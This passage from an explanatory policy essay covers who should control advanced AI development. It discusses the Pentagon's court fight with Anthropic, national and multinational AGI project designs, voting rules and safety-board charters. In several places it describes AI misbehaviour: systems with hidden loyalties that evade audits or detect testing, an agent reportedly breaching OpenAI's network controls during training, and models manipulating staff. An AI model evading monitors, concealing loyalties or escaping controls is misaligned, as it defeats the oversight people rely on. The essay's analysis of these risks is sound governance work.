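The label also lets the Pentagon stop its contractors from using Claude on Pentagon work. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic estimates its lost business at billions of dollars, but no court has confirmed this estimate.

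Hegseth had relied on two laws, and courts reached opposite results on them. On 27 August a federal court in California struck down the designation made under a law about adversaries who might compromise military systems. The court also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law behind it covers manipulation by "any person", and the majority held that it does not require hostile intent.

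According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority accepted that Anthropic's way of training Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model after delivery. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes some of the evidence. Researchers at one agency had put questions to Claude that it would not answer, and the company had objected to a possible operation as a breach of its terms. The Pentagon feared that people might die if a model refused to cooperate during a mission. The dissenting judge thought that this law, too, required malicious intent.

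Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The petition was still pending two days later. Morse thought the court would probably grant it because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

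If the ruling stands, the government may be able to treat other American suppliers the same way when their usage limits conflict with its needs, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out. The Pentagon can also change suppliers. By June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude in classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

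OpenAI says its own Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If this is accurate, the Pentagon was willing to accept some limits, and its dispute with Anthropic may have been partly about who interprets them. An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how its armed forces operate. That is a good argument for letting the legislature set the limits, but a much weaker argument for having no limits.

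### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September President Trump and executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the name the administration now uses for all AI.) The companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" to check whether their systems behave as intended, and to prevent unintended hacking, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* notes that signing was voluntary and that the agreement appears to have no legal force. Trump presented it as self-regulation and has ruled out federal regulation of AI. The published accounts mention no matching limits on what the government may do with the companies' systems.

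Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and its other members run the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research and engineering, and the government's personnel office. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff. The announcement mentioned coordination but no powers or timetable. *The Task Force Is Real*, a post in the White Rabbit Report newsletter, later cited a Politico story saying that the Force's charter gives it 120 days, with an option to extend, to report on subjects including risks, civil liberties and overregulation.

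On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force, which will be its main contact with Clayton's group. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* reports that, under the memorandum establishing the task force, prosecutors should notify it on request before they seek charges in AI cases. This could prevent conflicting cases, but it could also give political appointees an early chance to protect a favoured developer or pressure another. Congress may look into such dealings. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* expects the newly elected Democratic majorities to investigate the companies' conduct over the past two years.

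None of these steps gives Washington control of a leading model. Even the National Security Agency's testing under a June 2026 executive order is voluntary. The government has gone furthest toward control as a customer, showing that it can impose large costs on a company that refuses its terms.

### China's arrangements

China's leading developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI, are also companies, and there is no firm public evidence of a single national project to build AGI. But the state has more ways to direct them. A 2017 intelligence law requires organizations and citizens to assist with intelligence work. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The state can also gain influence over a company by buying a small stake. In 2021, a state-backed investor bought 1% of the main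 Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, and received one of the subsidiary's three board seats.

A Chinese developer in Anthropic's position could not expect a court to overrule the government, because the courts answer to the Communist Party. The state could therefore quickly combine several companies into one project, and outsiders might not learn of it for some time.

### Arguments for and against a national project

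Supporters begin with security. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that private start-ups could not protect superintelligence from foreign spies and that the US government would have to take charge. The research organization RAND defined five levels of protection for model weights. The third would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders, and the fifth is meant to stop the most capable states. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached even the third. Companies may need the government's help to reach the fifth, but intelligence agencies could give it without owning the models.

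A national project could also slow down more easily. Given the size of the leads in 2026, an American rival would probably overtake a company that paused for three months, while a single American project could pause that long and still be ahead of China. Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether centralizing is wise, wants any such project to keep the option of abandoning the race if it finds that safe development isn't feasible. But a government would probably create the project to win the race, and its leaders would have staked their careers on winning.

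Supporters can also argue that an elected government has a better right than a handful of executives to make decisions that affect everyone. This is true for its own citizens. Belfield thinks a project shared with allies would be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than a national or corporate one.

Secrecy weakens the democratic argument even at home. Harry Truman learned what the Manhattan Project was building only after he became president in 1945, although he had been vice-president for nearly three months. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a formal channel for dissent, in which a representative speaks for an anonymous objector, but the people who receive the complaint would still work within the project.

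Other critics fear the reaction abroad. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned that an American crash programme would alarm China and could provoke sabotage, since a rival could not trust the winner to leave it alone. Because companies are already racing, a national project might not speed up development much, but it would make it harder for either government to treat the other's progress as ordinary business.

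In *Should there be just one Western AGI project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought leaned against centralizing, mainly because it would concentrate power. They found its effects on racing and security uncertain.

### Why rulers have needed other people

A ruler who breaks the constitution needs soldiers to enforce orders, officials to carry them out and workers to keep the economy going, and can fail if enough of them refuse. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, enough legislators got past the troops at the parliament to vote it down within hours, partly because many soldiers were reluctant to use force.

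The fewer people an illegal seizure of power needs, the fewer chances it has to fail. If it needs 50 key people, each with an independent 5% chance of refusing or exposing it, the chance that nobody does is 0.95^50, or about 8%. If it needs only five, the chance is 77%. The real odds would differ, because refusals aren't independent when people watch what their colleagues do, and because soldiers often obey, as they did in Beijing in 1989.

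In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove most of this protection, even in an established democracy. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems openly loyal to that one person. This might look like ordinary modernization, since soldiers and civil servants are already expected to obey orders. But American soldiers swear an oath to the Constitution and may refuse unlawful orders, while a system trained only to obey its commander would carry them out.

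The people who train a system might also make it loyal to them in ways that ordinary tests don't reveal. A national project would make this more dangerous because every agency would get its systems from one source. If several developers supplied the government, one developer's systems could help check another's.

Exclusive access is a danger even if the systems have no improper loyalties. A few officials could use the best models for strategy, persuasion and cyber operations while legislators, courts and opposition parties had much weaker ones. Centralization would widen this gap because the project would restrict access for good security reasons.

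All of this depends on AI that can replace most of a state's workforce or give its users a very large advantage. No system could do either in late 2026. Davidson and colleagues think company executives could use the same methods, so leaving development to companies wouldn't remove the danger. A national project is riskier in one respect, because its leaders would already command an army.

### Provisions and how leaders could evade them

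A statute could set public rules on what anyone may order the systems to do. For example, it could require the systems to refuse to help suspend an election or defy a court. This would reduce the danger of systems loyal to one person, and it would bind the executive more firmly than a supplier's contract. Officials might evade the statute by interpreting it in secret. From 2006, the US government relied on a secret interpretation of a public law to collect the phone records of most Americans, who learned of it only from a leak in 2013. The statute should therefore require the government to publish its interpretations. It should also cover every copy of the model, or officials could keep an unrestricted version.

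Giving legislators and judges access would reduce secrecy, and letting them use the systems for their own work would reduce the gap in capability. But a president could comply with an access requirement by briefing very few people. American law already lets the president inform only eight members of Congress about the most sensitive covert operations. Judges may defer to the executive on national security, as the D.C. Circuit did, and they are slow. That court ruled almost seven months after Hegseth's decision, which could be too late if AI research were already fully automated.

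Another provision would give several independent people or agencies access to the best systems and require at least two of them to approve sensitive instructions. This would offer little protection if one person could appoint and dismiss them all, so one of the approvals should come from someone the president can't remove. But American constitutional law limits Congress's power to give executive powers to such a person. Davidson and colleagues also recommend buying AI for critical functions from several providers. A single national project would rule that out unless it preserved some competition.

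Independent auditors could look for hidden loyalties by examining the training records and checking that the deployed model is the one they tested. But leaders could obstruct them by showing them a copy without the hidden loyalty, denying them security clearances or dismissing them. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, without the notice to Congress that the law requires. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. Even auditors with secure jobs might miss a well-hidden loyalty, particularly if the model detected that it was being tested.

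Finally, the project's authority could expire after, say, two years unless the legislature renewed it. This would stop an emergency measure from becoming permanent by default. But renewal can become routine. Congress put an end date on a major foreign surveillance power in 2008, then extended it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. Expiry alone would also leave the weights and chips with whoever ran the project, so the statute would have to name who receives them. Otherwise, officials could transfer the model to another agency and carry on under a different law.

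## Running the project jointly among states

A joint project is a single AI development effort that several states own and govern. It would reduce the main danger of a national project, because no leader could command it alone. Other governments could vote against a bad order or withhold the money and chips it required. How much they could do depends on the founding treaty, and existing proposals differ greatly in how much power they would give to countries other than the United States.

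### From a shared laboratory to a world monopoly

Supporters of a joint project often ask for a "CERN for AI". Twelve European states founded CERN, a particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954. Its members contribute roughly in proportion to national income, but each has one vote on the governing council. CERN's convention excludes military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results. Scientists from other countries can join its experiments, so a country without a vote on the council still has access to the knowledge.

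Belfield finds the CERN analogy useful for costs. Accelerators outgrew the budgets of universities and then of small countries, and the largest AI training runs are following the same path. But CERN's discoveries have little military value, so its members have never had to decide whom to trust with them. A joint AI project would have to keep its model weights secret, so it would need rules on access that CERN's convention doesn't contain. The United States would also be unlikely to accept having only one vote, like every other member.

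Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a much stricter arrangement, in which only one international body could develop advanced AI. Its members would ban all other training runs above about 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic calculations in training. Any country could join, though powerful states such as the United States and China might start the project. MAGIC would begin with narrow systems for problems such as curing cancer and share the results with all members. It would build more general systems only after showing that the earlier ones were safe. Vetted scientists would do the work in a closed facility, perhaps in Singapore, and countries that stayed out would face export controls on AI chips.

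Hausenloy and colleagues don't give a formula for contributions or a voting rule. This is a serious gap in a plan for a world monopoly, because someone would have to decide when a system was safe enough to build or release. *Taking control* (2023), which restates the plan, leaves that decision to "world leaders and AI experts", who may well disagree.

The main precedent in the MAGIC proposal is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty under which states phased out chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Industry had substitutes for those chemicals, so a country that complied gave up fairly little. A country that stopped developing AGI might give up its best source of growth and military power, and would have to trust MAGIC to share both.

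### Intelsat and its changing votes

In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), MacAskill and Hadshar prefer the commercial precedent of Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global communications satellite network. The United States had the technology and money to build the network alone. It chose partners mainly because it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War, and it needed other governments to allow ground stations on their territory.

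In August 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements. COMSAT, a private company that Congress had created for the purpose, managed the network and bought satellites from other firms. The members invested capital and paid for the service, and in return they received a share of the profits and free access to the technical data.

Each member's share of the votes depended on its use, so the United States, which made the most international telephone calls, began with about 60%. Its share fell as other countries joined, but the agreements limited the newcomers' total to keep the American share from dropping below 50.5%. On 14 kinds of important decision, the United States also needed the support of members with another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to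 agree. If members were still deadlocked after 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% for some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, so Europe could delay those decisions but not block them forever. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

In exchange for this early control, the United States promised to negotiate permanent agreements later. Those took effect in 1973 and capped the American share at 40%, however much the country used the network. COMSAT lost its management role by 1979, and a new assembly gave each country one vote. By then the network had covered the world for a decade. A Soviet rival remained small, but regional satellites and undersea cables eventually took much of the business, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

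This is good evidence that a country with a large technological lead will sometimes share control. But the United States agreed to renegotiate when everyone expected its lead to shrink. If AI progress widened the leader's advantage, the other members would have less to bargain with each year, and a promise of better terms later would be worth little. Sharing technical data would also be harder, because an AGI system would itself be a military asset, whereas armed forces built separate satellite systems for secret work. But American AI developers depend on chip-making machines from the Netherlands and chips from Taiwan, which gives today's allies more leverage than Europe had in 1964.

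MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) turned the model into a draft treaty. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. China could join later. The United States would own 52% of the project, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Later investors could buy 23%, and the last 10% would go to all countries "in good standing", meaning those that had neither attacked members nor trained frontier models without permission. Votes would be allocated by ownership, but companies that bought shares could not vote.

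The United States could settle routine matters alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or setting limits on whose interests it serves, would require two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. However, the United States might be able to meet the voting requirement alone. If companies bought the entire 23%, which would carry no votes, countries would hold the other 77%, and the United States would have 52/77 of the votes, or 67.5%. That is just over two thirds, so only the rule about founders would restrain it. Drafters could avoid this by counting the threshold against all shares, including those without votes.

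The treaty would also be interim, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Five years after AGI could be too late if the project had already given its largest member a decisive lead.

### Allies without a vote

Belfield's allied partnership would give other governments less formal power. The United States would lead a group of democracies that might include Britain, the Netherlands, France, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia, together with the main AI and chip companies. Governments, companies and investors would share the cost. Belfield considered three voting rules (unanimity, one vote per state, and votes weighted by contribution) but thought all of them risked deadlock or the United States being outvoted. The United States would therefore probably make the decisions and consult the others, who could object or leave.

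The closest precedent is the F-35 fighter programme, in which partner countries received technology, contracts and places in the delivery queue according to how much they contributed. The programme became notorious for delays and cost overruns. It also showed how little protection a partner has without a vote when the United States expelled Turkey in 2019 for buying a Russian air defence system. A partner that has already received its aircraft can keep flying them for a while, but the operator of the AI system could immediately cut off an ally that used it over a network.

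The right to leave gives a member the most leverage while the project still needs what that member supplies. The Dutch government could threaten to withhold chip-making machines at the start, but it would lose much of that leverage once the United States had enough chips. Similarly, Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, and the United States then shut them out of decisions and refused them access to the bomb after the war.

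| Design | Members | Funding | Votes | Access to the system | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN model | States that join | By national income | One per state | Open results | Can join the research |
| MAGIC | Any state | Members, with no set formula | No rule given | Vetted researchers; all members share the benefits | No large training runs or advanced chips |
| Intelsat for AGI | Nine founders, then others | Investment in return for ownership | By ownership, with extra rules for major decisions | Founders jointly hold the keys to the weights | Limited access and some profits if in good standing; otherwise no AI trade |
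| Allied partnership | The United States, allies and companies | Governments, companies and investors | The United States decides | The United States first, then partners | May lose access to the best chips; later agreements with rivals |

### What a share of the votes is worth

Votes inside the project could become extremely important. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers whether the first AGI project would become a world government in practice after a large enough burst of AI progress. But a state's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence.

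Suppose that one state has 52 votes and four others have 12 each. The Banzhaf index measures how often a member is decisive, meaning that a group of supporters wins with that member and loses without it. To calculate the index, one counts the possible groups in which each member is decisive and divides each member's count by the sum of all members' counts.

If a proposal needs 51 votes (50% plus one), the large state can pass it alone. It is decisive in all 16 possible groups that contain it, including the one in which it has no partners, and the small states are never decisive.

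At a threshold of 60, the large state needs at least one partner. There are 15 ways to choose one or more partners from four, so the large state is decisive 15 times. A small state is decisive only when it is the large state's only partner, which happens once for each of the four. The total is 15 + 4 = 19.

At a threshold of 75, the large state needs at least two partners. There are six ways to choose two partners, four ways to choose three and one way to choose all four, so the large state is decisive in 11 coalitions. A small state is decisive when exactly one other small state has joined the large one. This happens in three coalitions for each small state, or 12 times across all four. Together, the five states are decisive 23 times.

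| Votes needed | Large state's decisive cases | Each small state's decisive cases | Large state's power | Each small state's power |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 51 | 16 of 16 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 60 | 15 of 19 | 1 | 79% | 5% |
| 75 | 11 of 23 | 3 | 48% | 13% |

The threshold of 60 does little to limit the large state, because it can make a deal with whichever partner asks for the least. The small states would have much more power as a bloc. If all four always voted together, neither side could pass anything without the other at a threshold of either 60 or 75, and each side would have half of the power. European governments negotiated as a bloc over Intelsat to strengthen their position, and MacAskill wants the smaller founders to form a coalition before they approach the United States.

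The index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, although allies tend to vote together. It also doesn't show that the large state can block any proposal under all three thresholds, which it can do because the others have only 48 votes combined. If stopping training required a vote, the large state could keep the training going against everyone else's wishes. If continuing required a vote and the threshold were 75, any three of the small states could stop the training.

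### Delay, leaks and a single point of failure

International projects can be very slow. The seven members of ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, signed their agreement in 2006 and hoped to start operating it about ten years later. They now expect to begin research in 2034. Intelsat moved much faster. Its interim agreements came two years after the American law, and a satellite was in orbit eight months later. But COMSAT had ordered that satellite before the agreements existed, and the permanent terms came into force only in 1973, four years after negotiations on them began. From 2024 to 2026, a leading AI model stayed on top for a median of seven weeks. At that pace, the lead would change about 15 times during two years of talks.

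Forethought has also published a plan for a much faster negotiation, in which the United States would pause frontier development for one month when AI crossed a set threshold and invite other countries to draft treaties. A month might be enough for governments to finish a text that experts had prepared years earlier, but it seems unlikely to be enough to write one from scratch. It is also unclear whether anyone could enforce the resulting treaties.

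Adding members also increases the number of people who could leak secrets. Klaus Fuchs, who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, was a German-born British citizen, although several Americans also spied for the Soviets. Belfield would keep the project's computers in the United States, protected by its security agencies. MacAskill would instead encrypt the model weights and divide them among the nine founders, so that six would have to cooperate to unlock them. A thief who broke into one government's storage could then not unlock the weights. The scheme would protect the weights less at the data centres, which need them unlocked to run the model.

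Under a monopoly, one mistaken judgment about safety could also affect every advanced system in the world, with no independent developer to notice it. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that several research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one. They suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as a possible compromise, though it would be harder to secure.

The country that hosts the computers could seize them. To prevent this, MacAskill would put half of the computing power outside the United States and give the leaders of all the founding members access to kill switches. If each leader could use a switch alone, New Zealand could shut down a project in which it might have 2% of the votes, which is a stronger power than any in the voting rules. This would make an American takeover harder, but it would also expose the project to a false alarm, a hacker or blackmail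 by one government. Requiring any two or three governments to act together would remove most of that risk and still protect against the United States.

The exclusion of poorer countries is harder to fix. The nine founding countries in MacAskill's plan have roughly 760 million people, less than a tenth of the world's population, and he concedes that the arrangement is unjust to most of the others. He defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get any meaningful international control. The plan sets aside 10% of the project for countries in good standing, with half of that divided equally among them and half by population. If 190 countries qualified, one with 80 million people would receive about 0.08% of the project. If the project made a profit of $1 trillion, that country would get about $10 per person, while the United States, with its 52%, would get about $1,500 per person. The poorer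 country would have paid nothing for its share but would have almost no say in the project.

MAGIC is formally more inclusive because any state could join, but membership without a voting rule doesn't guarantee influence. One vote per state would help poorer countries, though the votes would still represent governments rather than people. The United States kept the Intelsat negotiations out of the United Nations partly because it expected poorer countries to demand one vote per state.

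### The veto in 1946

The allied designs avoid a difficult question about vetoes by leaving China out at the start. A project that included both leading powers would have to decide whether either could veto action against itself. The first attempt at international control of nuclear weapons broke down partly over this question.

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mining onward. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of those it had. The five permanent members of the Security Council could normally veto its decisions, but Baruch insisted that no state should be able to veto its own punishment for breaking the rules.

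The Soviet Union wanted the United States to give up its bombs first. It also refused to give up the veto, because the United States and its allies had a majority in the United Nations and could have outvoted it. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Soviet opposition then stopped the plan in the Security Council, and in 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

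Both sides had a reasonable case. A rule is of little use against the strongest violators if they can block it, but a great power won't join a body in which it expects to lose every important vote. Intelsat avoided this dilemma because it had only one superpower member, which was guaranteed a veto.

The comparison between AI and the atomic bomb is imperfect. Only one country had the bomb in 1946, while Chinese AI developers have trailed American ones by months. An AI model is also far easier to copy and hide than a bomb, though inspectors might find AI chips easier to track than nuclear equipment. According to Belfield, one to three companies control many steps in the chip supply chain, whereas each type of controlled nuclear equipment has between six and 59 manufacturers.

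### Stopping instead of building together

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) reject joint development. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Their draft agreement of November 2025 has the same limit on training runs as the MAGIC proposal, 10²⁴ operations, but would let nobody exceed it. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The agreement would also restrict research into better algorithms, since these could make a model dangerous even below the limit.

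The United States and China would lead the agreement through an executive council, which could later admit other states. With only two members, neither could change the rules without the other, so each would have a veto. This veto would be less dangerous than the one Baruch opposed, because both countries would also use their own intelligence services to check compliance. China could block a joint response to a Chinese violation, but it couldn't stop the United States from discovering the violation and imposing sanctions.

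Scher and colleagues disagree with supporters of a joint project mainly about alignment. They argue that nobody knows how to align a superintelligent system, and that an international body would know no better than a company. If they are right, a joint project could fail as badly as a private one. If alignment turns out to be manageable, the halt they propose could needlessly delay enormous benefits for decades. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would sacrifice useful AI, give up the American lead and perhaps expose secrets during inspections, and that governments don't yet have the political will for it.

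A halt would at least require fewer decisions. The two powers would have to agree on what to forbid, but not on whose values to train into a shared system or who could use it. They would still have to decide when the halt should end, and either could use the veto to prolong it.

### How far the United States and China have gone

The two governments made some progress in late 2026, but on much smaller matters. In September they agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said that they would share testing methods and set up a direct channel for warnings about serious AI incidents (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

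Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that they announced no major breakthrough. Washington had tightened its chip controls only days earlier. Bessent then said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Trump has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

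A warning channel requires little of either side, and neither can hold the other to an unwritten promise about military AI. MAGIC or a halt would require both to admit inspectors to their data centres and give up projects they consider vital. So the talks are evidence that limited exchanges are possible, but only very weak evidence that either side would accept shared control. They are less informative about the allied designs, which could begin without China, although Trump's opposition to international regulation would be an obstacle there too. MacAskill thinks the details are still worth working out, because an event could suddenly change political opinion and leaders might then move quickly.

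## Setting the rules for dangerous decisions

A small group inside the first organization will decide when to train, use and release its most dangerous systems, regardless of who owns it. A charter can specify in advance who those people are, what evidence they need, how many of them must agree, and what happens if they reach no decision. OpenAI and Anthropic have written rules of this kind for themselves.

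### Five decisions that need a rule

A new model can be dangerous well before the public can use it. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a thief could steal it, its developers could misuse it, or it might escape human control before its training finishes. Her plan for a government project therefore has checkpoints before a large training run, after the run's main phase, before staff use the model, and whenever the model gets more access to data, systems or computing power. A charter also needs rules for public release, which is not among her checkpoints, and for restarting work after something goes wrong.

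The table gives one workable set of rules, which follows her plan where it applies.

| Decision | Who proposes | Who can block | On what information | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start a large training run | Research team | Safety board | Forecast of the model's abilities; plan for containing it | The run does not start |
| Use a model internally | The team that wants it | Safety board, for each type of use | Test results; plan for emergencies | The model stays isolated |
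| Release a model | Product managers | Safety board | Tests by people outside the product team | The model stays unreleased |
| Let AI do AI research | Head of research | Safety board | How fast research is going; whether people can still check it | Systems keep their existing permissions |
| Resume after an incident | The team that had to stop | Safety board | Cause of the incident; what has changed since | Work stays stopped |

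Any request that gets no answer is refused. This rule is easy to enforce before work starts, but a training run already under way continues until somebody stops it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a stricter default, which the company set in August 2026. If its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity.

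On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's network controls. California's lawsuit against the company alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for two more hours before human reviewers intervened, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. No court has tested the claim. If it is accurate, and the alarm was of the most serious kind, staff overran their deadline by at least an hour. OpenAI has since built a control that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, but somebody still has to give the order. A stricter rule would stop the run automatically after 30 minutes and require a person to restart it, though false alarms would then waste more computing time.

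AI research by AI has no obvious starting date. Developers already use models to write code and run experiments, and the models' share of the work can grow every month without anyone proposing a change. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the board to set firm limits on these systems' authority and require more supervision as research speeds up. A charter would also need a measurable trigger for new votes, such as each halving of the hours needed for a standard set of research tasks.

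### A board that judges only technical safety

In Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, Congress would give a civilian board of technical experts the legal authority to approve or forbid training a large model at a new level of computing power. The board would also decide whether the project could use a model for specified kinds of research. It could order staff to report to it, and it would have the same access as on-site contractors to data centres, information and people.

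To pass a checkpoint, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe in a particular setting. American nuclear regulators similarly require reactor designers to show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. A separate team with no part in managing the risks would estimate the probability of a catastrophe at each checkpoint. If the technical teams could not make their case, the project would not proceed. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet make a full safety case for systems much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary.

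She limits the board to technical safety so that it doesn't become too powerful itself. It could halt a training run, but elected leaders and diplomats would decide how to negotiate with other countries afterwards. Technical and political questions still overlap, however. Directors who fear that a rival is catching up may accept more risk without noticing. If the project wanted to use a model to forecast a rival's moves, the board could check how often the model invented facts, but it would be poorly qualified to judge how the rival would react.

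Hastings-Woodhouse suggests simple majorities for reversible, lower-risk decisions, such as approving a new test or changing what staff must report. A supermajority would be needed to pass any checkpoint and to make decisions that might be irreversible, such as using a newly trained model internally or resuming training after a pause. On a board of nine, a two-thirds rule would allow four members to keep work stopped.

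A weakness of this division is that a reversible change to the reporting rules affects what the board knows when it makes an irreversible decision. Five members could relax the rules one month, and six could approve a dangerous model the next because nobody had to report the warning signs. Drafters could avoid this by letting a simple majority tighten a safety rule but requiring a supermajority to loosen one.

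A board can't meet quickly enough for every emergency, so Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of the technical staff halt a training run, much as Toyota lets anyone on a production line stop the line. A designated officer would carry out the order, and would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. The person who called the halt would have to justify it in writing, perhaps within an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, up to the board. The main objection is that a spy or saboteur could use the same power, but the need for senior approval would limit the damage to a short delay.

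### What a supermajority costs

Suppose that each of nine directors has a 30% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous step and a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a safe one. If they judge independently, the chance that at least *m* of them approve a dangerous step is

Σ C(9, *k*) × 0.3^*k* × 0.7^(9−*k*), summed from *k* = *m* to 9,

where C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* directors from nine. For a safe step, 0.3 and 0.7 change places.

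| Votes needed | Dangerous steps approved | Safe steps approved |
|---|---:|---:|
| 5 of 9 | 10% | 90% |
| 6 of 9 | 2.5% | 73% |
| 7 of 9 | 0.4% | 46% |
| Any number, if all rely on one briefing | 30% | 70% |

Whether to require a sixth vote depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose the board considers 1,000 proposals, of which 100 are dangerous. Compared with a five-vote rule, a six-vote rule stops about seven more dangerous proposals and rejects about 154 more safe ones. The six-vote rule is therefore better if one wrong approval does more harm than 21 needless rejections. That is probably not the case for a new testing method, which the board can drop if it doesn't work, but it very likely is for a model that could cause an irreversible disaster.

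If two of the nine seats are empty and the rule still requires six votes, the board approves only 33% of safe steps. Managers might then look for ways around the board. A charter should state whether the threshold counts all seats or only the directors present, and set a deadline for filling vacancies.

The directors may also not judge independently. If they all rely on one executive's briefing, and the briefing is wrong 30% of the time, the board approves 30% of dangerous steps whatever the threshold. If they rely on it in half of their votes, a six-vote rule still errs in 16% of cases, which is worse than a five-vote rule with independent directors. Getting the directors separate sources of information can therefore matter more than raising the threshold. (The 30% figure is only for illustration. Nobody has measured how often directors misjudge AI risks.)

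Outside experts could be one such source. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four groups (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the assessment, they may see unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. But in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak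 to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. The assessors would be most useful to a board if they reported to it directly and could interview anyone.

### The powers and record of OpenAI's committee

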